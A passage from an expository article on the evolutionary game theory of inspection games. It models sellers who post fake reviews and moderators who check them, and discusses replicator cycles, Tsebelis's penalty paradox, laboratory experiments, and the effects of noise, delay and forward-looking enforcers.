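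In the reference example, ω² is 1.5 and ω is about 1.22, so small disturbances oscillate with a period of 2π/1.22, or about 5.1 units of time. If a unit of time is a month, a small cycle takes about five months. The cycle speeds up when both sides have more at stake and slows down when x* or y* is close to one. Its period also depends on how often people compare results. If only the moderators did so twice as often, the period would shrink by a factor of √2.

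### One cycle in four phases

Suppose half of the sellers manipulate and half of the moderators check. Fake reviews just break even at this checking rate. Checking is well worth it, because it breaks even when only a quarter of sellers manipulate. More moderators therefore start checking, so manipulation loses money and starts to decline. Checking keeps rising until x, the share of sellers who manipulate, has fallen to 25%, and peaks there at about 68%.

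From then on, most of the sellers that moderators check are honest, so moderators gradually stop checking. Manipulation keeps falling, to a low of about 8%, because more than half of the moderators are still checking.

Fakes become profitable again once the checking rate drops below 50%. At first few sellers notice, because there are few manipulators left to copy. Checks still don't repay their cost, so the checking rate keeps falling, to about 32%.

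In the last phase, more than a quarter of sellers manipulate and fewer than half of the moderators check. Manipulating and checking both have higher payoffs than their alternatives, so both spread until the system returns to 50% manipulation and 50% checking. The whole loop takes about 5.5 units of time.

Checking peaks after manipulation does, and in small cycles the lag is a quarter of a period. Hofbauer notes the resemblance to the classical predator-prey equations. Moderators correspond to the predators, which multiply while prey are plentiful and starve after the prey have gone.

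### Why the loop closes

The four phases alone do not show that the system comes back to exactly the same point. It could spiral slowly inwards or outwards while going through the same phases. To rule this out, divide the defenders' equation by the attackers' equation, which eliminates time, and collect the terms in x on one side:

(qrx − k)/(x(1 − x)) dx = (b − a − qpy)/(y(1 − y)) dy

Integrating both sides shows that the quantity

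H = k ln x + (qr − k) ln(1 − x) + (b − a) ln y + (qp − b + a) ln(1 − y)

stays constant along every path. In the reference example, H = ln x + 3 ln(1 − x) + 4 ln y + 4 ln(1 − y). It has a single peak of about −7.79, at the interior fixed point, and falls without limit towards the edges, where one of the rates is 0 or 1. A path therefore runs like a walk around a hill at constant altitude, and has to end where it began. The four coefficients are all positive under the same conditions that make all four corners saddles.

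We can also use the conserved quantity H to find the size of a cycle without solving the equations over time. At the start (0.5, 0.5), H is 12 ln 0.5, and it keeps that value throughout the cycle. Manipulation reaches its highest and lowest points when y is 0.5, where the condition on H reduces to x(1 − x)³ = 1/16. The solutions between 0 and 1 are x = 0.5, the high point, and x of about 0.08, the low point.

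Hofbauer shows that the two-by-two system has the form of a frictionless mechanical system, with H in the role of energy. After a shock, the system keeps oscillating at its new amplitude, as a frictionless pendulum would. Hofbauer also advises against standard numerical solvers for these equations because they do not keep H constant. Any spiral that appears in a simulation because H drifts is a numerical artefact.

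### Averages over a cycle

Although the rates never settle, their averages over a full cycle do not depend on the size of the cycle. Let u = ln(x/(1 − x)) and v = ln(y/(1 − y)), the logarithms of the odds that a seller manipulates and that a moderator checks. The replicator equations then become

du/dt = b − a − qpy and dv/dt = qrx − k.

After a full cycle, u returns to its starting value, so the right-hand side of its equation must average zero over the cycle. The average checking rate is therefore (b − a)/(qp), which is y*. Likewise, from the equation for v, the average manipulation rate is k/(qr), which is x*. Hofbauer and Sigmund state a similar theorem for a single population that stays away from the edges.

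Since ln x also returns to its starting value after each cycle, (1 − x)(b − a − qpy) averages zero over a cycle. Subtracting this from the previous average shows that x(b − a − qpy), the average payoff among sellers, also averages zero over the cycle. It follows that the average of xy equals x* times y*.

Manipulation and checking are therefore uncorrelated over a complete cycle, even though checks drive the cycle. Checks affect how fast manipulation grows or declines, so a researcher would need to compare checking with the *change* in manipulation to see their effect. A researcher who compared only the monthly levels of the two might wrongly conclude that checks do not deter manipulation.

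### Why no mixed point attracts

Attraction is also absent with other costs and with more than two strategies. In the coordinates u and v, the speed of u depends only on v, and the speed of v only on u. We can cut a patch of starting points in this plane into thin horizontal strips. All points in a strip have the same v and move sideways at the same speed, so the strip keeps its length. Vertical strips keep their length for the same reason. The patch can shear and bend, but its area stays the same.

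A patch therefore cannot shrink onto an interior fixed point, so no interior fixed point is asymptotically stable, whatever the payoffs. The same argument works with more than two strategies on each side, with volume in place of area. In terms of the original rates x and y, volume stays constant after time is rescaled by a factor that depends on the system's position. This rescaling changes the speed along the paths but not the paths themselves.

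Hofbauer credits the discovery to Ethan Akin and cites a remark in a 1983 paper by Ilan Eshel and Akin. *Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games* (Alishah and Duarte, 2014) gives the same attribution and extends the mechanical description to contests among more than two groups.

Reinhard Selten had reached a related conclusion in 1980 without using an equation of motion. He studied contests between animals in different roles, such as owner and intruder, and proved that no mixed strategy in these contests meets Maynard Smith and Price's criterion that deviators must do worse than the rest. At a mixed equilibrium every strategy earns the same against the other side, so deviators can do worse only by meeting one another. This happens within a single population, where hawks injure each other when they become too common. Sellers who manipulate never play against other sellers, so an excess of manipulators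 earns as much as other sellers until the moderators react, and nothing pushes the mix back directly. Hofbauer describes volume preservation as the dynamic equivalent of Selten's result.

Volume preservation allows a centre but does not guarantee one. With three strategies per side, Hofbauer finds that interior fixed points with imaginary eigenvalues are usually unstable. Paths drift away from them, but so slowly near the point that only a long simulation shows it. The inspection game avoids this instability because it is a rescaled zero-sum game. Apart from terms that do not affect a player's own choice, one side's gain is a fixed multiple of the other side's loss. Hofbauer and Sigmund conjecture that isolated interior fixed points are stable only in games of this kind.

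### The penalty paradox

According to the formula for x*, the penalty has no effect on how many sellers manipulate. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) made this point about drivers and police, contradicting the standard economic theory of crime. If the fine for speeding goes up, drivers slow down at first. The police then find fewer offenders and patrol less, and drivers speed up again. In equilibrium, the higher fine reduces patrols and leaves speeding as common as before.

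Tsebelis proves the same for rewards. Social programmes that make an honest life more attractive also lower policing and leave the crime rate unchanged, just as raising the effort a does in the marketplace. He applies the argument to regulated firms, economic sanctions between states and discipline inside organisations. To reduce violations, he recommends changing the payoffs of those who enforce the rules. A heavier penalty is still useful because it reduces monitoring.

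Tsebelis also claims that players need not calculate to reach the equilibrium, because drivers and police who simply adopt whatever worked better last time end up at the same rates. Under the replicator equation, the system never reaches those rates, although its averages over time match them. The paradox therefore survives in a weaker form: the penalty does not change *average* manipulation, but it can greatly change the swings around that average.

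This example again starts at (0.5, 0.5), but p doubles from 10 to 20. Since p includes the lost benefit of 5, the sanction triples from 5 to 15.

| Starting from (0.5, 0.5) | p = 10 | p = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average manipulation | 25% | 25% |
| Range of manipulation | 8–50% | 0.8–79% |
| Average checking | 50% | 25% |
| Range of checking | 32–68% | 7–53% |
| Average catches per encounter | 10% | 5% |

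After the increase, manipulation is as common as before, and undetected fakes rise from an average of 15% of encounters to 20%. The platform also catches half as many fakes and employs half as many checkers, which could easily be mistaken for success.

The swing widens because the fixed point has moved away from the starting point. From a different start, doubling p can shrink the swing. For example, a system starting at (0.25, 0.25) would cycle at p = 10 but stand still at p = 20. A case more relevant to policy is a platform already at rest at the old fixed point, with 25% manipulation and 50% checking. Doubling p sets off a cycle there. Checking is now twice as common as deterrence requires, so manipulation falls to 1.4%. Moderators then stop checking, and manipulation rebounds to 74%. An evaluator would find a strong deterrent effect after one unit of time, but would conclude during the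 rebound that the penalty had backfired.

The paradox holds only when the contest has no stable corner. In the reference example, if the fine p is below 5, manipulation is profitable on average even when it is checked, so all sellers manipulate. Raising p past this threshold cuts average manipulation from 100% to 25%, but raising it further doesn't change the average.

### Oscillating enforcement

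Andreozzi (2002), in *Oscillations in the Enforcement of Law*, applies the replicator equation to two large populations in the inspection game. He finds that enforcement and violations are likely to oscillate and that violations on average equal their Nash equilibrium value.

Andreozzi was responding to a doubt about whether anyone would play the equilibrium. A player in the inspection game can secure the equilibrium payoff by playing safe, which means choosing the strategy with the best worst case. In the marketplace, a seller gets zero at equilibrium and can guarantee zero by staying honest. Manfred Holler had suggested that this might be why the economic theory of law enforcement yields no clear predictions. Andreozzi shows that the average frequency of violations stays the same even if some players in both populations play safe. For instance, if a third of the sellers always stay honest,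 the other two thirds manipulate 37.5% of the time on average, and the average across all sellers is still 25%.

Andreozzi states the result for all rules under which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster. This is plausible for the oscillations, but the derivation of the averages also requires growth to be exactly proportional to the payoff advantage. If people react weakly to small differences and very strongly to large ones, the average reaction over a closed cycle is still zero, but the average payoff advantage need not be. Average manipulation can then differ from x* by an amount that depends on the size of the oscillations, which the penalty affects.

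### Objections to Tsebelis

As evidence, Tsebelis cites Daniel Nagin's 1978 review of deterrence research for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the data insufficient to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support because failing to confirm an effect does not show that there is none. Tsebelis also mentions that legal systems may become stricter when crime rises, which would hide any deterrence in the statistics. Cycles would add more noise to those statistics.

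Tsebelis's extension to longer lists of crimes and patrols has a gap. It assumes that a two-player game with no equilibrium in pure strategies has exactly one in mixed strategies, which is true when each player has two strategies but not in general. A counterexample combines two copies of the inspection game and gives both players a large bonus whenever they choose the same copy. It has no equilibrium in pure strategies and at least two in mixed strategies, one in each copy. With several kinds of violation, a penalty may also eliminate one kind from the equilibrium. Tsebelis's theorem allows for that case, but the case weakens the slogan that penalties do not matter.

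William Bianco raised a different objection in a 1990 exchange with Tsebelis. According to Rauhut and Junker's *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009), he argued that a potential offender might make a deal with the inspector and refrain from crime. This objection is reasonable for a factory with a regular inspector, but weak for drivers or online sellers, who rarely meet the same enforcer twice.

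The assumption that enforcers relax as soon as violations fall is more open to objection. Tsebelis considers a fully rational police force facing a short-sighted public, and argues that the outcome is the same because the police would always want to cut patrols that deter everyone. But a force with foresight would know that violations return when patrols stop. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, solves this problem for a single inspector who plans ahead against a population of short-sighted offenders. Such an inspector does as well as one who can commit to a fixed probability of inspection.

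The gain from commitment can be large. Suppose that each undetected fake does harm worth 5 to the platform and that the value r of a catch is just the harm it prevents. At the interior fixed point, 15% of encounters contain an undetected fake, which costs 0.75 per encounter, and checks cost another 0.5. A platform that could commit to checking slightly more than half of the time would drive out manipulation and pay only the 0.5 for checks. If it also doubled p, it could commit to checking a quarter of the time and pay 0.25. With commitment, the higher penalty saves money and manipulation stays near zero, as long as the platform keeps checking even when there is nothing to find.

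Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, concludes that stronger incentives to enforce the law increase violations even when the inspector chooses before the offenders do. This contradicts Tsebelis's advice to change the enforcers' payoffs.

### Laboratory tests

The question is hard to answer with field data because penalties, policing and crime all influence each other. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, therefore tested the game in a laboratory experiment with 196 participants. Rauhut and Junker describe the design in detail and analyse what appear to be the same data.

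The participants, students in Leipzig, first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half of them then became potential thieves and half became inspectors, roles they kept for 30 rounds. In every round the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could take money from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to uncover one person's decision, and received 10 points if it was a theft. A detected thief lost 6 points in low-punishment rounds and 25 in high-punishment rounds. Half of the sessions began with 15 rounds of low punishment, and the other half with 15 rounds of high punishment.

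Inspections always detected a theft if there was one, so q is 1 and the formulas predict a theft rate of 5/10, or 50%, under both punishments. The predicted inspection rate falls from 5/6, or 83%, to 5/25, or 20%. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the 15 round averages.

| Condition | Theft: predicted | Theft: observed | Inspection: predicted | Inspection: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
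| Low punishment, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Low punishment, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| High punishment, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| High punishment, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |

Higher punishment reduced inspection, as Tsebelis predicts, but it also reduced theft. *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game* (Rauhut 2006), an early presentation of the experiment, estimates by regression that theft fell by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15, whereas the theory predicts no change in theft and a fall of 63 points in inspection.

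The potential thieves responded sensibly to the inspectors they faced. In the sessions that began with low punishment, about 52% of inspectors inspected during that phase, so a theft earned 5 − 0.52 × 6, or roughly 1.9 points, on average. Under high punishment, about 36% inspected, and a theft lost 4 points on average. The inspectors reacted too little, inspecting too rarely when punishment was low and too often when it was high.

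One likely reason is that a point was worth 10 cents to a potential thief but only 2 cents to an inspector. With 60% of potential thieves stealing, an inspection earned an average of one point, so an inspector who didn't inspect gave up about 2 cents per round. A potential thief who passed up a profitable theft lost about 19 cents. Exchange rates don't affect the equilibrium prediction, but they may well affect the speed of learning. Rauhut also fits a learning model to the decisions and finds that people learn only slowly in this game.

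If inspectors adjust slowly, 15 rounds are a short time, and the experiment mostly measures the immediate effect of a penalty, which Tsebelis concedes exists. In three of the four conditions, inspectors still had a clear incentive to move towards the predicted level of inspection when the observations ended. In the fourth, where high punishment came first, theft was so close to 50% that inspectors had almost no incentive either way. The results therefore refute the claim that penalties leave crime unchanged within a few dozen decisions, but they are much weaker evidence about a police force and a public that adjust to each other for decades.

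Rauhut and Junker draw a stronger conclusion, that punishment deters only because people are not fully rational. They simulate 1,000 potential thieves and 1,000 inspectors who choose the better option given their past experience. Without errors, the theft and inspection rates oscillate and their averages lie close to the equilibrium values, much as in the replicator equation. With random errors, the oscillations shrink and punishment begins to reduce theft. Decisions that are about half calculation and half chance reproduce the observed rates well.

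The fit shows that error can explain the data, but slow learning and weak incentives could produce the same pattern. Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the form of the errors matters too. No amount of chance reproduces the observed rates if it affects only what people believe about the other side, so they had to let it affect the whole decision.

### Who gains from a stalemate

When neither side dominates, manipulation and honesty both persist, as do checking and not checking, but the fixed point can lie almost anywhere. For example, x* is 1% if a check costs 0.04 instead of 1, and 90% if it costs 3.6. Few buyers would call the second case balanced, even though both cases have the same four saddles and the same closed cycles as the reference example.

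In all of these cases, however common manipulation is, the sellers' average payoff over a cycle is zero, the same as for honesty. Their profits in the good phases offset their losses in the bad ones. The defenders' average loss, however, rises with x*. With harm of 5 per undetected fake, it is 5 times x* per encounter, including the cost of checks. That is 0.05 when checks cost 0.04, 1.25 in the reference example and 4.5 when checks cost 3.6.

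Within a single cycle, either side can also appear for a long time to have won. In the cycle with the doubled penalty, manipulation stays below 5% for about 43% of the time and above 50% for about a quarter of it. At its lowest point, 0.8% of sellers manipulate, which would be less than one person in a marketplace of a hundred sellers. In the equations, manipulation can recover from any positive share. Real populations consist of whole individuals, and Ishikawa and Fontanari look for a way to resolve the penalty paradox in finite populations.

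## What makes the cycles die out or grow

Crime and enforcement rise and fall in practice, so Ishikawa and Fontanari regard the closed cycles of the inspection game as a better match than a static equilibrium. But the cycles close only because neither the crime rate nor the enforcement rate directly affects its own growth. Almost any change that makes the model more realistic breaks this condition, and the cycles then shrink or grow.

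The trace is the sum of these direct effects at the interior fixed point. If an extra term makes the trace nonzero and the system still oscillates, the size of small swings changes in proportion to e^(trace × t/2). In the reference example, a trace of −0.1 shrinks each swing by about a quarter. Even a tiny negative trace makes the fixed point asymptotically stable, and a tiny positive one makes it repelling.

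### Costs that depend on how common a behaviour is

Suppose that a check becomes more expensive as more moderators check, because the quick cases run out or the platform has to pay overtime. With k = 1 + y, the defenders' equation in the reference example becomes

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4x − 1 − y).

Sellers still break even when half of the moderators check. A check now costs 1.5 at that level, so moderators break even when 1.5/4 = 37.5% of sellers manipulate. If more than half of the moderators check, the cost of a check rises and the share who check falls back. The trace is −y*(1 − y*) = −0.25, so small disturbances shrink at half that rate, 0.125 per unit of time. Each swing is a little more than half as large as the one before.

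Large swings die out too. The quantity H, which stays constant in the basic model, now grows at the rate 8(y − 0.5)² if its coefficients are set using the new fixed point. Any path that starts with both populations mixed therefore converges to that fixed point, where H is highest.

Rising costs also weaken the penalty paradox. If the penalty p doubles from 10 to 20, sellers break even when a quarter of the moderators check. A check then costs 1.25, and manipulation settles at 1.25/4, or about 31%, instead of 37.5%. Because the higher penalty means fewer checks are needed, each check costs less and is worthwhile at a lower manipulation rate.

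In *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009) describe this kind of feedback as a self-defeating externality. When people switch strategies, the payoff of the strategy they leave improves by more than that of the strategy they join. Hofbauer and Sandholm also prove that a strict version of this property requires interactions within a population. If payoffs depend only on the other population, the effects can at best cancel exactly, as they do in a zero-sum game.

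The feedback can also work in the other direction. Tools for writing fake reviews may get cheaper as they spread, because sellers share templates and suppliers compete. Suppose the effort of a manipulation is a = 1.25 − x, which equals the reference value of 1 when a quarter of the sellers manipulate. The interior fixed point stays at (0.25, 0.5), but more manipulation now makes further manipulation more profitable. The trace is x*(1 − x*) = 0.1875, so each small swing is about 60% larger than the last. H falls at the rate 4(x − 0.25)², and the path spirals outwards towards the edges without settling into a repeating cycle.

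Both effects may be present at once. If a falls by s for each unit of x, k rises by c for each unit of y, and the fixed point stays where it was, the trace is 0.1875s − 0.25c, so the swings widen only if s is more than a third larger than c. The formula also applies when s or c is negative. Fake reviews that lose their effect as they multiply make s negative, which damps the cycle, and checks that get cheaper with scale make c negative, which widens it.

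Damping does not always weaken the penalty paradox. Suppose k is constant again, but buyers grow more sceptical as fakes spread, so that b = 5.25 − x. The interior fixed point is then attracting, but moderators still break even at x = k/(qr) = 25%, so doubling p still changes only how many of them check. A higher penalty lowers manipulation at the fixed point only if the moderators' break-even condition depends on how many moderators already check.

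Kolokoltsov and colleagues find a stable interior point in a model in which enforcement gets more expensive at the margin. Applied to the marketplace with a marginal cost of 1 + y, their best-responding inspector sets y = 4x − 1 at every moment, within the limits of 0 and 1. Near the fixed point the sellers' equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(12 − 32x).

Manipulation again settles at 37.5%, but without oscillating, because the equation contains only one rate. A small disturbance shrinks at a rate of 7.5, sixty times as fast as when moderators imitate each other.

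At the fixed point of their model, the crime rate equals the marginal cost of enforcement divided by what enforcement brings in per violator. If the total cost of enforcement is proportional to the square of its level, doubling the total loss of a caught violator cuts crime to a quarter. Half as much enforcement is then enough, which halves its marginal cost and so halves crime. Crime halves again because the inspector keeps the fine, so a heavier fine brings in more per violator.

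### Random switching and noisy choice

People also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to payoffs. A seller may try a fake review out of curiosity, or a new moderator may skip checks out of ignorance. If every seller and every moderator switches to the other behaviour at a small rate m, the equations become

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b − a − qpy) + m(1 − 2x) and

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(qrx − k) + m(1 − 2y).

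The added terms pull both rates towards one half, most strongly near the edges. With m = 0.05, the interior fixed point of the reference example moves only slightly, to about (0.252, 0.516), but small disturbances now shrink at a rate of about 0.13. The corners are no longer fixed points, because extinct behaviours come back. A few sellers would experiment with fakes even in an entirely honest marketplace. Doubling p now lowers manipulation from about 25% to 22%.

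Under random switching, a mistake that loses a lot of payoff is no less likely than one that loses a little. The logit rule is more plausible here because under it people choose the better option more reliably when more is at stake. The odds of manipulating are e^(advantage/T), where the advantage is the payoff from manipulating minus the payoff from honesty, and T measures the noise. At T = 0.5, an advantage of 0.5 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, while an advantage of 2 gives odds of about 55 to 1.

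Adding noise of this kind to the replicator equation gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[b − a − qpy − T ln(x/(1 − x))] and

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[qrx − k − T ln(y/(1 − y))].

The new term is negative when more than half of a population uses a strategy and positive when fewer do. It is zero at an even split, and its magnitude grows without limit as the share using the strategy approaches 0 or 1. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, obtain these equations for two learning agents that estimate the value of each action and choose an action by the logit rule.

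In the log-odds u and v, the extra terms are −Tu and −Tv. The area of a patch of starting points, which stays constant in the basic model, now shrinks at the constant rate 2T. Kianercy and Galstyan conclude that no closed cycle can exist with any positive amount of noise. For games with the circular incentives of the inspection game, they also show that exactly one interior rest point exists and that every mixed starting point leads to it.

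They suspect that the lasting cycles reported in an earlier simulation study of such a system were actually slow convergence. The two are easy to confuse when T is small, because swings shrink at the rate T. With T = 0.01, each swing in the marketplace would be only about 5% smaller than the last, and a plot of a few cycles would look like a closed loop. With T = 0.5, a disturbance would shrink to about a twelfth of its size in a single cycle.

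At this noise level, manipulation settles at about 28% and checking at about 56%. Doubling p lowers manipulation to about 15% and checking to about 30%. The effect of the penalty comes entirely from the moderators' noise:

| Who chooses with noise (T = 0.5) | Manipulation at p = 10 | Manipulation at p = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 25% |
| Sellers only | 25% | 25% |
| Moderators only | 25% | 11% |
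| Both | 28% | 15% |

In the third row, sellers break even at p = 20 when a quarter of the moderators check. Moderators who choose with noise reach that share even though each check loses them about 0.55 on average. They therefore keep manipulation below the level at which checking would break even for them, and the stronger deterrence depends on their continuing to check at a loss. This may be why punishment began to reduce theft when Rauhut and Junker added random errors to their simulation. A platform that sees a penalty working could also ask whether its moderators would keep checking if they knew they were losing by it.

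Noise can also change the outcome of contests without cycles. In games with two stable corners, Kianercy and Galstyan find a critical noise level above which only one rest point remains. In the cybersecurity contest with gains of 0.05 − 0.1y from attacking and 0.15 − 0.3x from defending, for example, whichever side gets ahead wins outright when there is no noise. If the noise level T exceeds about 0.043, both populations settle at an even split wherever they start. Noise therefore stabilises the mixed point in both types of contest. Any amount is enough if the point is a centre, but in the cybersecurity example the noise must be strong enough to overcome the forces pushing the populations away from the point.

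### Different ways of copying

The cycles can stay closed under other imitation rules. Rieder (2009), in *Evolutionary Games and Imitation Dynamics*, studies rules under which people switch at a speed proportional to some power of the payoff difference. A power of one gives the replicator equation, and a power of zero describes people who copy any better behaviour regardless of the size of the gain. Rieder proves that every path in the circular two-by-two game remains a closed cycle under all of these rules. The growth of each rate is still a function of that rate multiplied by a function of the other, so dividing one equation by the other still gives a quantity that stays constant.

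The cycles depend on players switching by imitating others. Suppose instead that sellers calculate the payoffs themselves and switch to the better option even if nobody around them uses it. While fakes are profitable, honest sellers switch at a rate proportional to the gain, so dx/dt = (1 − x)(4 − 8y). While fakes are unprofitable, manipulators switch back, and dx/dt = x(4 − 8y). If moderators behave the same way, the swings die out because the more people have switched, the fewer are left to switch. Any patch of starting points then shrinks in area at the rate |4 − 8y| + |4x − 1|.

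Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that this rule converges to equilibrium in a large class of games that includes zero-sum games, and they prove the same for people who always move towards the best reply to the current state. In the marketplace, the damping weakens as the payoff differences shrink, so small swings take a long time to disappear. Even so, the market should be steadier in the long run if moderators can read a profitability report than if they only watch their colleagues.

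John Maynard Smith proposed a version of the replicator equation that divides payoff differences by the population's average payoff. For the marketplace it reads

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4 − 8y)/(C + x(4 − 8y)) and

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4x − 1)/(D + y(4x − 1)),

where C and D are baseline incomes large enough to keep both averages positive. In a single population, the division changes the speed along a path but not the path itself. Two populations generally have different averages, and as *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007) explains, no common change of clock can then remove both denominators.

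*Coevolutionary Dynamics* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2005) compares the two versions for matching pennies, a zero-sum game with the same circular incentives. The standard equation gives closed cycles, while Maynard Smith's version makes the interior point asymptotically stable. The area argument extends this result to the marketplace. Dividing by the average payoff shrinks the area of every patch in log-odds coordinates, because the more a population uses a profitable strategy, the higher its average payoff, and a higher average slows the strategy's further growth.

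The trace at the fixed point is still zero. The damping is proportional to the square of the payoff differences, so it nearly vanishes close to the point. When both sides have a baseline income of 10, a cycle in which checking swings by ten percentage points around its fixed point loses only about 1% of its size per turn. *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes* (2007) describes these oscillations as weakly damped.

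According to Traulsen and colleagues, how individuals copy each other determines which version of the equation applies. If each individual compares itself with one randomly chosen peer, as the sellers do here, the standard equation results. Maynard Smith's version results if individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoff relative to the population average. In a social setting, this would require everyone to know that average. Maynard Smith's version might suit a marketplace in which sellers reinvest their profits and their market share grows with their income relative to the rest.

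### Reacting to old information

Moderators often learn about manipulation late, for example from a monthly report. If they react to the manipulation rate of a time τ ago, their equation becomes

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(qrx(t − τ) − k).

The delay makes the fixed point unstable without moving it. Checking keeps rising for a time τ after manipulation falls below the break-even level of 25%, which pushes manipulation lower than it would otherwise have gone. When manipulation climbs back above 25%, moderators again respond late, which lets it rise further.

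With a delay τ, a small disturbance that changes as e^(λt) must satisfy λ² = −ω²e^(−λτ), where ω is the frequency of the original cycle. Without a delay, λ is iω and the swings stay the same size. For a short delay, λ is approximately iω + ω²τ/2, so disturbances grow at the rate **ω²τ/2**. In the reference example, ω² is 1.5, so a delay of 0.1 gives a growth rate of 0.075. If time is measured in months, that delay is three days, and each swing is almost 50% larger than the one before.

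A delay on the sellers' side has the same effect, and the two delays add together. Faster reporting to moderators can therefore compensate for sellers who are slow to notice that checking has increased. The formula predicts that delay matters most in contests that cycle quickly.

Damping can keep the fixed point attracting despite some delay. With checks that cost 1 + y, the point still attracts if moderators see the manipulation rate with a delay of less than about 0.13 time units. In the logit version with T = 0.5, the limit is about 0.7 time units, or roughly a seventh of a cycle. If T is larger than about 1.35, no delay can make the point repel.

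Research on delay has concentrated on single populations, where a mixed point can attract even without noise or changing costs. *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays* (2017) proves that such a point can lose its stability when the average delay passes a threshold, and that a stable cycle can take its place, a transition called a Hopf bifurcation. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) finds that, in a game where behaviour and payoffs influence each other, a delay of any length destabilises the point only if the delayed reaction is strong enough relative to the immediate one. This condition does not protect attackers and defenders without damping, because they have no immediate reaction to counter the delayed one.

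The effect of a delay also depends on what is delayed. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* compares two models of a single population. If players imitate on the basis of old payoffs, the population settles at the mixed point when the delay is short and oscillates around it when the delay is long. If new players inherit their strategy from parents who played some time ago, the population settles at the mixed point whatever the delay.

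Delay and noise together can produce a cycle that neither dies out nor reaches the edges. With T = 0.5 and a delay above 0.7, the fixed point repels the rates, but the noise terms become strong enough near the edges to keep them within fixed limits, so the rates keep oscillating. Noise and delay set the size of these oscillations, whereas the closed cycles of the basic equations keep whatever size the last disturbance gave them. If crime and enforcement do rise and fall with a characteristic amplitude over decades, delay and noise seem a better explanation than a centre.

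### A defender who looks ahead

So far the defenders have reacted to manipulation, early or late. A platform that fixes its checking rate in advance takes away the feedback that drives the cycle. If it holds y constant, the sellers' equation in the reference example is

dx/dt = −8(y − 0.5)x(1 − x).

At any constant checking rate y above one half, manipulation dies out. It falls from 25% to 1% in about nine units of time at y = 0.55 and in about 44 at y = 0.51, so the lower rate saves little money but takes about five times as long.

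Holding y fixed is also risky, because the platform has to know where sellers break even. If a fake review is worth 5.5 to them instead of 5, the break-even checking rate is 56%, and a platform that holds y at 55% will end up with a marketplace full of manipulators. Moderators who react to what they find would correct this error without knowing the sellers' payoffs.

In Andreozzi's *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, an inspector who plans ahead does as well as one who can commit, but does not necessarily eliminate violations. In a 2008 working paper with the same title, Andreozzi states that an inspector who plans ahead may tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one. The marketplace example shows how both statements can be true and what determines whether planning ahead leads to fewer violations or more.

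Suppose first, as before, that the value of a catch is just the harm of 5 that it prevents. When half of the moderators check, the sellers' payoffs are balanced and the platform can hold manipulation at any level. Each manipulation costs it 5 × 0.6 = 3 on average, since 40% of them get caught. Lowering manipulation takes a burst of extra checking, but the benefit then lasts for good. The long-run level that balances the cost of the burst against the discounted benefit satisfies

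δ(1 − 4x) = 24x(1 − x),

where δ is the platform's discount rate. At a discount rate of 5% per unit of time, the platform checks everyone for about 1.3 units of time, until manipulation has fallen from 25% to 0.2%, and then returns to checking half of the encounters. A platform with a discount rate of 100% stops at 3.7%, and one that ignores the future altogether stays at 25%.

Suppose that the defender gets 5 for each catch and bears none of the harm. The short-sighted equations do not change, because the value r of a catch is still 5. But each manipulation now earns the defender 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average. The long-run level of manipulation x satisfies δ(4x − 1) = 16x(1 − x), which gives about 99% at a discount rate δ of 5%. A patient defender of this kind lets manipulation spread and then keeps it going for the income.

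Kolokoltsov and colleagues give the inspector a payoff that lies between these cases. At the level of enforcement where violators break even, the inspector collects as much in fines as it loses to violators who escape. Crime then costs the inspector nothing on balance, and the forward-looking inspector has the same fixed point as the short-sighted one at any discount rate.

They show that with rising marginal costs this fixed point is a saddle, and they describe it as unstable. That description is misleading for an inspector who plans, because the inspector can choose the initial level of enforcement. For a given initial crime rate, one level puts the system on the path that leads to the fixed point. Paths that start at other levels move away from it.

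Kolokoltsov and colleagues report that crime and enforcement spiral away from the fixed point when the inspector has falling marginal costs. They argue that such an inspector prefers extremes, enforcing hardly at all when crime is low and strictly when it is high. The preference for extremes is convincing, but the spiral is doubtful, because with falling marginal costs the condition they use to find the best enforcement level gives a local minimum of the inspector's objective instead of a maximum. They concede that the exact optimal policy is hard to describe in this case.

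### When rewards for catches backfire

A higher reward for catches lowers manipulation in the basic model, but raises it in Andreozzi's *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, where the inspector moves first. The same reversal can happen in the marketplace. Suppose again that each undetected fake does harm worth 5, and that the platform's owners pay the moderation department a bonus for each catch. If the department sets its checking rate first, it has two sensible options. With a rate just above one half, nobody manipulates and the department pays 0.5 for checks. With a rate just below one half, everybody manipulates, so the department still pays 0.5 for checks and undetected fakes cost another 3, but it earns the bonus in 40% of encounters.

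The second option is better for the department if the bonus exceeds 3/0.4 = 7.5. With a bonus of 8, moderators who react only to current payoffs would cycle around a manipulation rate of about 10%, well below the original 25%, but a department that plans ahead would choose to have all sellers manipulate. The patient defender described above also switches from suppressing manipulation to encouraging it when the bonus passes 7.5. A bonus is therefore safest when the people who receive it cannot influence the overall level of checking.

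Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, note that such conflicts of interest limit commitment in practice. Policy makers delegate enforcement to agencies with their own goals, and offenders may not believe an announced inspection rate. The paper cites the police department of Ferguson, Missouri, which focused on raising revenue from tickets, and the ranking of competition authorities by their successful prosecutions.

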